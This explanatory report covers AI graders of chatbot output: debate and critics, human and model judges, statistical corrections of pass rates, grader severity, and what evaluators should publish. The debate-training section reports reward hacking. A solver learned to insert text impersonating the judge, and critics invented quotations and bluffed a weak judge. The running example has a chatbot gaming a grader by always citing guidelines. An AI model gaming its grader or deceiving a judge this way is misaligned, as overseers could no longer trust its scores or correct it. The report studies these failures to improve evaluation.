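Better critics can also expose errors in the reference labels. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, debate appeared to raise the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted from 30% with answer-only judging to 90%. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. One task's instructions specified a series of dates that included both the start and the end. From 1 to 10 January there are ten such dates, but the test required nine, so it failed solutions that the judge had rightly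 accepted. A review done mostly by models flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. It found nine of ten bugs that users had already reported publicly, but humans have done little to check the 57% figure.

### Does the judge check the critic?

The preprint explains its results with two conditions. The critic must be better than the answer-only judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. To test the second condition, the researchers used transcripts to measure how often judges that reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own. In the three successful pairings, these judges had done so in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

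In the June post, Elasky and colleagues keep the condition about the critic's ability, but suggest that a judge starts to verify arguments only above some level of capability, which varies by task. They are also less confident that good judges reach their own conclusions. They now say that much of the gain probably comes from the critic's better classification, with the judge "rubber stamping" it. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is probably because the questions critics get wrong are harder.

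The two accounts can both be true, because a judge may write out a check and still adopt the critic's conclusion, and because the rates of checking above cover only verdicts that turned out to be right. A judge adds something only if it can reject the critic's mistakes. On the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so an evaluator who trusted the critic could have used the critic's verdict without the judge.

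Every critic in these experiments came from the same model family as its judge, so the two may miss the same errors. Critics from other families could raise objections that the judge would have missed, but the experiments didn't test this. They also included only eight comparisons, all on tasks with exact answers, so they don't establish either condition for advice, essays or research plans.

### People who read a debate

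Human judges may respond differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to choose between a true and a false statement about a scientific development, such as nuclear fusion or mirror-image molecules. Participants then read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the debates, each side made three short speeches for its assigned statement. In the consultancies, participants questioned a single consultant assigned to defend the true statement in some runs and the false one in others.

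The study's total of 507 people covers five experiments. The main comparison uses 172 of them:

| | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 people | 18 people | 57 → 73 |

The first choice is an answer-only baseline, because participants saw both statements but no arguments. Debate improved on it by 16 points, which was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Only four people in the debate group switched from a right answer to a wrong one. About 19 would have done so if people had just guessed again, which could have produced some improvement because the group started below 50%.

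Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. But for human judges they report no direct test of debate against consultancy, and a significant change in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ. Their figures imply that final accuracy was 9 points higher with debate than with consultancy, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 24. Accuracy also improved by 19 points more with debate, with an interval from about 2 to 36 before any correction for multiple tests. This second comparison favours debate, but the consultancy group started 10 points higher and so had less room to improve.

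The consultants had to defend the false statement in half of the runs, so persuasive consultancy could be expected to move people toward false statements as well as true ones. It made people much more confident but no more accurate. Someone who grades a chatbot's replies while reading the chatbot's own explanations runs a similar risk.

Even after a debate, accuracy was 57.6%, which is not clearly above the 50% that guessing would achieve. The participants also weren't experts, and a pharmacist who already knows about warfarin may gain less from a debate about it.

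Rahman and colleagues (2025) also found debate better than consultancy in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which used human and model judges with mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Model judges given human-like personas did better than both people and model judges without personas. Carro and colleagues report that their participants gained more accuracy than Rahman's, but started from a lower level.

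Carro and colleagues had less success with models. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges probably knew the relevant facts from their training data, so the debates could add little and might lead them to abandon a correct answer. The researchers also instructed some models to start with false beliefs. Debate then helped Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 10 points, but the models may have been following that instruction more than weighing the arguments.

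### Several judges watching the same debate

Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and took each group's majority vote. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debates and 62.5% afterwards, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. The groups combined participants from several experiments, so these gains are not directly comparable with the smaller individual result. Individuals in the debate and group-discussion experiments were right about 61% of the time after reading, so most of the improvement came from the debates rather than from voting.

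Discussion after the debate didn't make people more accurate. In groups of two to four, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Adding two models to the discussion made no clear difference.

For panels of models, the mix of judges mattered more than the number. Seven different judges improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussing a debate, while seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority switched sides more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Carro and colleagues varied the models and their personas together, so either could explain the advantage of the mixed panels. They didn't test whether voting works better than discussion when the judges are different models.

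### Training with an opponent

These experiments all test debate on finished models. An opponent may matter more during training, when a system has thousands of chances to learn what a fixed grader gets wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts provide the reward.

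The researchers trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, it also saw a critic's short argument against the solution. One model played both solver and critic and learned from both roles. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the fraction of votes accepting the solution, and the critic's was the fraction rejecting it, so six accepting votes gave them 0.75 and 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

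They followed the judge's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, and FN the number of right ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0. The guideline-counting grader from the start of the report would score 0.63 before training. After training it accepts every solution, which counts as 0 by convention.

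| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They had only three baseline runs and four debate runs.

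The results after the peak matter more than the two extra points, because a developer without true answers can't see when accuracy peaks. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. The solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

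Exploitation continued in other forms. The solver still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a number should be real or complex, though this rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. The critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely confirmed them, because it received more reward when the judge rejected them.

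In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also stopped the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, the solver's accuracy improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that its easier problems may have contributed to the difference in results.

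Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and bluffed, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver rebut the critic made the judge more accurate, and made the solver nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and one critique. Rebuttals made no difference in Elasky's experiments on finished models or in preliminary training runs with the normal judge. They may therefore be worthwhile mainly when a system is training against a weak judge.

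Debate training is slower and more expensive than training with a judge alone. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The developer also has to generate the critiques and maintain more complicated software. In preliminary tests, a cheaper version with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone, and the solver exploited the judge faster when the judge was asked to compare two solutions. A single critique from a fixed model may therefore be enough to grade finished outputs but not to provide a training reward.

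### When an opponent is worth its cost

The medicines developer can test a critic on a few hundred replies that pharmacists have already labelled. It should record the grader's verdict without the critique, the critic's own verdict, and the grader's verdict after reading the critique. It should also try a stronger grader without a critic.

| Result on the labelled replies | Sensible choice |
|---|---|
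| The critic alone is no better than the grader alone | Keep the single grader |
| A stronger grader alone does as well as the grader with a critique | Use whichever is cheaper |
| The grader with a critique does no better than the critic alone | Use the critic as the grader |
| The grader with a critique does better than either alone | Add the critique |

The developer can test whether the grader checks the critiques it reads by planting false ones. For example, the developer could attach an invented objection to 50 safe replies that the grader passes, and a confident endorsement to 50 dangerous replies that the grader fails. If the verdicts usually change to match the critique, the grader isn't providing an independent check, and a critic trained to win could learn to mislead it.

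The developer can then compare using the critique with having a pharmacist read more replies. Suppose the chatbot writes 1,000 replies, and the grader passes 750, of which 100 are wrong. With a critique, the grader fails 30 of those wrong replies, but also 40 right ones it had passed. A pharmacist who takes three minutes per reply would need three and a half hours to read those 70 and find the 30 errors. To find 30 errors among randomly chosen passes, the pharmacist would have to read about 225 replies, which would take more than 11 hours.

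Ignoring computing costs, the critique saves time if the extra replies the grader fails are wrong more often than the replies it passes. Here, 43% of the extra failed replies are wrong, compared with 13% of the passed replies. If the critique had led the grader to fail only 5 wrong replies along with the same 40 right ones, 11% of the extra failed replies would have been wrong, and reading randomly chosen passed replies would have been slightly more efficient.

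An opponent is also more useful when the grader can check its objections. For example, the grader can check "The reply allows ibuprofen, but the patient takes warfarin" against a drug reference. An objection like "The reply is not reassuring enough" leaves the grader with the same judgment to make as before, and some pressure to agree. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect on subjective questions, and none of the experiments here tests debate on open-ended advice.

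If the developer wants to use the grader's verdicts as a training reward, the evidence favours training the critic alongside the chatbot and limiting the length of the critic's objections. Pharmacists should then label fresh samples throughout training and check the objections as well as the replies. In Kenton's experiment, invented quotations easily swayed a weak judge, and a critic that convinces the grader with false objections would teach the chatbot to avoid safe advice.

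## Correcting, reporting and rechecking the score

Once the developer knows how often the grader is wrong, it can estimate the pass rate that a perfect grader would have given. An observed pass rate combines right outputs that the grader passes with wrong ones that it passes by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

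true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The guideline-counting grader passed 75% of replies, with a sensitivity of 65 out of 70 and a specificity of 20 out of 30. From these figures, the formula gives 70%, which is the true rate.

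After the chatbot learned to cite a guideline every time, the grader passed 100% of its replies. With the old error rates, the formula now gives 112%. This impossible result shows that the error rates have changed, but a smaller change would give a wrong answer that looked plausible. Measuring the error rates again wouldn't help here, because a grader that passes everything provides no information about the true rate. Its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so the formula divides by zero.

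Uncorrected pass rates can be too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which overstates true pass rates below 75% and understates those above. If the grader's error rates are the same for two systems, it also shrinks the difference between them, so a real gap of 10 points appears as a gap of 6.

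### Error rates for each system

The correction can change which of two systems ranks first, for example when system B's wrong answers are more convincing than system A's, so the grader catches fewer of them.

| | Pass rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected with its own error rates | Corrected with system A's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
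| System B | 84% | 0.95 | 0.40 | 68.6% | 80.0% |

B leads by 4 points before the correction and trails by 4 afterwards. An evaluator who measured the grader's error rates only on A's answers and reused them for B would report that B leads by 7 points. The correction would then have made the comparison worse, because dividing by Youden's J, here 0.55, enlarges any error left in the gap. A smaller J enlarges the error more.

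Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this when comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the grader, the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones.

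Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J for each system before relying on a correction, and reporting the difference between the two J values with its interval. A difference clearly above or below zero means the systems shouldn't share error rates.

Sharing one correction between two systems can mislead even when the interval for the difference in the grader's J includes zero. On mathematics questions, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference just included zero. The two models were almost exactly equal in accuracy, but the shared correction put Qwen 9 points ahead, with an interval that excluded zero. An evaluator comparing two similar systems should therefore label both systems' outputs, even if an earlier check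 found similar error rates.

### Prediction-powered inference

A developer can also correct an average without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference starts with the grader's average on everything and adds the average difference between people and the grader on a labelled sample:

estimate = grader's average on all outputs + average of (human label − grader's score) on the labelled outputs

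Suppose the medicines developer has replaced its grader, and the new grader passes 80% of 5,000 replies from a new version of the chatbot. Pharmacists label a random 200 of the 5,000 replies.

| | Pharmacists pass | Pharmacists fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 139 | 25 | 164 |
| Grader fails | 9 | 27 | 36 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

On these 200 replies the grader's average is 0.82 and the pharmacists' is 0.74, so the estimate is 0.80 + (0.74 − 0.82) = 0.72. The individual differences are −1, 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.40. The 95% margin is therefore

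1.96 × √(0.40² ÷ 200 + 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 5,000) = 0.057

or 5.7 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone would give 74% with a margin of 6.1 points. For all its 5,000 verdicts, the grader has narrowed the margin by less than half a point.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader less weight when its scores correlate only weakly with the human labels. It multiplies the difference between the grader's two averages by this weight and adds the result to the pharmacists' average. The best weight in this example is 0.57, so the estimate is 0.74 + 0.57 × (0.80 − 0.82), or about 73%, and the margin falls to 5.2 points. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library for calculations of this kind, and expresses the gain as an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same margin without a grader. In this example, the 200 labels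 give an effective sample size of about 270.

The developer could get the same precision with simpler arithmetic by using the grader's scores to choose which replies to label. The pharmacists could label 160 of the replies that pass and 40 of those that fail, in proportion to their numbers. If they approve 85% of the passes and 25% of the fails, the estimated true rate is 0.80 × 85% + 0.20 × 25%, or 73%, also with a margin of about 5.2 points. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple sample grouped by the grader's scores, and adding further correction only if the improvement justifies the full cost.

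Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that is representative of the outputs whose scores it corrects. Suppose the labels for the grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 come from an earlier month, when 75% of replies were right, but only 50% are right now. The grader also passed 75% of the old replies, so the correction is zero. It passes 60% of the new ones, so the estimate stays at 60% instead of falling to 50%. The formula that uses sensitivity and specificity does give 50%, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it, but it works only if the grader's error rates have stayed the same.

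The choice between the two methods therefore depends on where the labels come from. With fresh random labels for each system, prediction-powered inference is usually better. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ was the only method that clearly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points when the true lead was 4.8, and most of its intervals missed the true value. If the developer has to reuse older labels, the sensitivity and specificity formula is safer, provided a small new sample shows no sign that the error rates have changed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output.

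### How many labels a weak grader can save

Evaluators most want a grader's help with new systems, which may be better than the grader. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the grader is no more accurate at the task than the system it grades, an unbiased correction can at most double the effective number of human labels. For example, an evaluator who needs 1,000 human labels without a grader still needs at least 500 with one, however many outputs the grader scores.

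The limit comes from the correlation, ρ, between the grader's pass-or-fail verdicts and the human ones. With unlimited graded outputs, the best possible multiplier is

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

In the pharmacy example, the correlation ρ is 0.52, so 200 labels could never give an effective sample size of more than about 275. An effective sample size of 400 would require a correlation of 0.71.

A yes-or-no question shows why a weaker grader can't reach that. Suppose the grader answers each question itself and fails the system whenever their answers differ. One of the two must then be wrong. If the system is at least as accurate overall, the grader is wrong in at least half of these cases, so an answer it fails is at least as likely to be right as wrong. Its passes still carry some information, so the grader can somewhat reduce the number of labels needed.

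The same effect can reverse a ranking. Suppose several systems correctly answer every question the grader gets right and differ only on the rest. The best system correctly answers the most questions that the grader gets wrong, so it disagrees with the grader most often and gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues illustrated this by using GPT-4's answers to mark a Claude model and hypothetical versions of that model with some of its errors corrected.

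In their experiments on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, the correction rarely reduced the number of labels needed by more than half, and it did so only when a leading model graded much weaker ones. The limit doesn't apply to a grader that is more accurate than the system, which might be possible if the grader has a reference answer or a drug database. The developer can check by calculating ρ from its own labels.

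Dorner and colleagues also showed that an agreement rate only loosely limits the error in a score. A grader that agrees with people on 85% of outputs could score a system up to 15 points too high or too low. Two systems' scores would have to differ by more than 30 points before that agreement rate alone guaranteed their order. After the chatbot's training, all of the guideline-counting grader's errors were false passes, so its score was too high by its full disagreement rate.

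Lee and colleagues compared their correction with having people label the outputs. Their formula implies that a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than 85% on both before the correction can give a narrower interval than the same number of human labels alone. At 90% on both, the correction helps when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chat replies. The first medicines grader, at 93% and 67%, does not meet it. With 200 labels and 5,000 graded replies, its corrected rate would have a margin of about 8 points, compared with 6 for the labels alone.

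### Severity and version changes

Graders using a scale can rank outputs in much the same order but differ in how harshly they mark. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured this difference, called severity, for 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. Each model scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, an older collection in which two trained people marked every essay.

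On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. But an evaluator comparing the two by their correlation with the human scores would see almost no difference (0.50 for Llama and 0.53 for Sonnet). The correlations for all 12 models fell between 0.47 and 0.56.

On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient models' average scores was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set, while the two trained markers differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with only two people exaggerates the contrast, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained markers'. The human scores for the ENEM essays came from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who marked each essay, so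 the evidence for the 219-point spread between models is stronger than the evidence that any one model is too harsh.

Severity also changed whenever a newer version replaced an older one.

| Change of grader | Average shift in score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
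| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 from one year to the next would see its pupils' scores fall by 13% of the scale even if their writing hadn't changed. The shifts had no consistent direction, even within the Sonnet family, so a developer can't predict the next one from the last. All the models ran on one hosting platform, and some of each shift could come from changes in how the platform ran them. The provider also withdrew access to Sonnet 4 during the study, so it couldn't grade the English essays.

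Sunkavalli had predicted that version changes would shift severity without changing agreement with people, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. A developer can therefore detect a version change from a fall in agreement, but can't tell from it how far, or in which direction, to adjust the scores.

To correct the grader's scores, Sunkavalli had it score some essays with known human scores, called anchors, and subtracted its average error on these from all its other scores. The typical error on new essays fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Sunkavalli recommends using 30 to 100 anchors. More complicated adjustments did little better or slightly worse.

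Subtracting an average error is the same adjustment that prediction-powered inference makes, and it works much better for averages than for individual essays. With 100 anchors for each version, it removed the false 133-point decline to within about 13 points, but the typical essay's score was still off by 160 points. With Nova Lite as the grader and a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays failed despite having passing human scores. Correcting with anchors cut this to 10%, but another 16% passed despite having failing human scores, so the corrected grades still disagreed with the human scores on about a quarter of the essays. Some of this disagreement may come from errors in the human scores. The study's preregistered plan didn't include these tests of the correction.

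Using a single adjustment also means assuming that the grader is equally harsh on good and bad work. On two of the four English essay sets, the models were harsher on the better essays. On another they were harsher on the worse ones, and on the remaining set there was no pattern in either direction. A developer with enough anchors should check the grader's harshness separately for strong and weak outputs.

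Repeating the calls made scores more consistent but not more accurate. Nine of the 12 models were consistent enough by the study's standard with one call, and the other three needed two. Even after averaging three calls, the best model agreed with a trained marker as closely as a second trained marker did on only one of the four English essay sets. The temperature setting caused 38% to 100% of the variation between calls, so a developer could remove much of it by changing that setting instead of paying for repeats.

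*Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (Zhao and Li, 2026) found the same gap between stability and accuracy on 996 school science answers. Three models scored each answer three times. The reliability of their averaged scores was 0.977 to 0.992, close to the maximum of 1, but their kappas with the official labels were only 0.49 to 0.59. With the same pass mark, GPT passed 69% of the correct answers and Qianwen passed 50%, so a pass mark chosen for one grader shouldn't be reused for another.

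Sunkavalli suggests regrading a fixed set of outputs on a schedule to catch version changes. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point Opus shift took about 100. The right size for the set therefore depends on the smallest shift that would affect a developer's decision.

### What to publish

Readers can't check a corrected score without knowing how the developer produced it. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni and colleagues set out 45 questions under five headings: the context, the evaluation criteria, the trial stage, the final grading process and the evaluation of the grader. Many questions need only a one-line answer, such as the grading model's exact version, the date of access or the settings. Others require the full prompts and an explanation of how the program turned verdicts into a score.

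They also cover decisions that published results often leave out. The developer should list the models and prompts it tried before choosing the final grader, report how each performed, and explain why it stopped trying others. It should describe what the criteria miss, what harm a wrong result could cause, and how it plans to maintain or retire the grader. These answers help readers judge whether the developer picked a favourable grader after seeing the results.

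None of the 45 questions is specifically about the grader's error rates on each system, but Fiedler's checklist covers them. Under the checklist, evaluators should state whether they corrected the score and by what method, how many labels they used, and whether the systems shared those labels. They should report sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, and explain which sources of uncertainty each interval covers. If J is low or differs between systems, they should weaken their claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable answer.

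*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes shorter guidance on auditing model graders, which Google published in October 2026. The guidance recommends that teams grade the same output several times and measure the variation, and compare the grader with experts using statistics that correct for chance. It also recommends using separate graders for criteria such as accuracy and tone, and running at least two models on the same outputs.

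The advice to score criteria separately has some experimental support. When Sunkavalli had six cheaper models score each of the five essay criteria in a separate call, the influence of one overall impression on all five scores roughly halved. Google treats large swings between runs as a sign of an ambiguous rubric, but the temperature setting can also cause them. Google also suggests that comparing models can reveal a decline in evaluation quality without immediate human review. That would catch a change in one grader but not an error that both share. A report on scaled scores should also include the average difference between the grader's scores and people's scores.

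### A completed report

The developer could fit the essential information about the new medicines grader on one page. The details below are invented, and the result uses the 5,000 graded replies and 200 labels from the earlier example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 72% of replies give safe, usable advice (95% interval 66% to 78%). The uncorrected pass rate was 80%. |
| Intended use | Tracking the chatbot's quality over time. Not for approving a release or for judging individual replies. |
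| What counts | The reply names any dangerous interaction and tells the patient what to do instead. Tone and citations earn nothing. |
| Outputs | One reply from chatbot version 3 to each of 5,000 adult patients' messages in English, October 2026. |
| Grader | One model, version of 1 September 2026, temperature 0, no reference answer. Full prompt attached. |
| Selection of the grader | Two models and four prompts tried on 120 other replies. All eight results attached. |
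| Human labels | 200 replies drawn at random from the 5,000. Three pharmacists judged each one without seeing the grader's verdict, and the majority decided. |
| Correction | Prediction-powered inference, chosen before labelling. The interval covers the sampling of replies and labels, but not errors by the pharmacists. |
| Errors | Sensitivity 94% (89% to 97%), specificity 52% (39% to 65%), J 0.46, agreement 83%, kappa 0.51. |
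| Repeatability | Across three runs on the 200 labelled replies, the verdict changed on 4. |
| Edit tests | The grader kept its verdict on 48 of 50 harmless edits and changed it on 31 of 50 dangerous ones. |
| Main weakness | The grader passed 25 of the 52 wrong replies. Eleven of the 25 named the interaction but gave a dangerous dose. |
| Comparison with version 2 | None. Nobody has measured the grader's errors on version 2's replies. |
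| Not tested adversarially | Replies to red-team messages, and replies from a chatbot trained on this grader's verdicts or selected by them. The result doesn't apply to either. |
| Not tested at all | Long conversations, other languages and questions about children. |
| Harm if wrong | Staff could overlook a rise in dangerous advice. |
| Recheck at once if | The grader's model, prompt or settings change; the chatbot changes; anyone uses the grader's verdicts for training; or official advice on a common medicine changes. |
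| Routine checks | Monthly: grade 100 stored replies again, and investigate if more than 5 verdicts change. Quarterly: have pharmacists label 50 new passes, and investigate if 13 or more are wrong. |
| Owner and expiry | Head of clinical safety. The result expires on 30 April 2027. |

The two routine checks detect different problems. Grading the stored replies again can reveal a change in the grader. If about 2% of verdicts normally change between runs, more than 5 changes in 100 verdicts would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Regrading can't reveal that the chatbot has started making mistakes the grader misses, because the stored replies stay the same.

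The quarterly labels test for that. About 15% of the grader's passes were wrong in the original sample. If that share hasn't changed, the pharmacists should find 7 or 8 wrong replies among 50 new passes, and they would find 13 or more only about 3% of the time. If the share had doubled to 30%, the check would detect it about 78% of the time. A developer that can't risk missing such a change for another three months should label more replies or check more often.

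The entry on adversarial testing requires the developer to build a stress set and measure the grader's error rates again before relying on the grader's scores for a chatbot trained on its verdicts.
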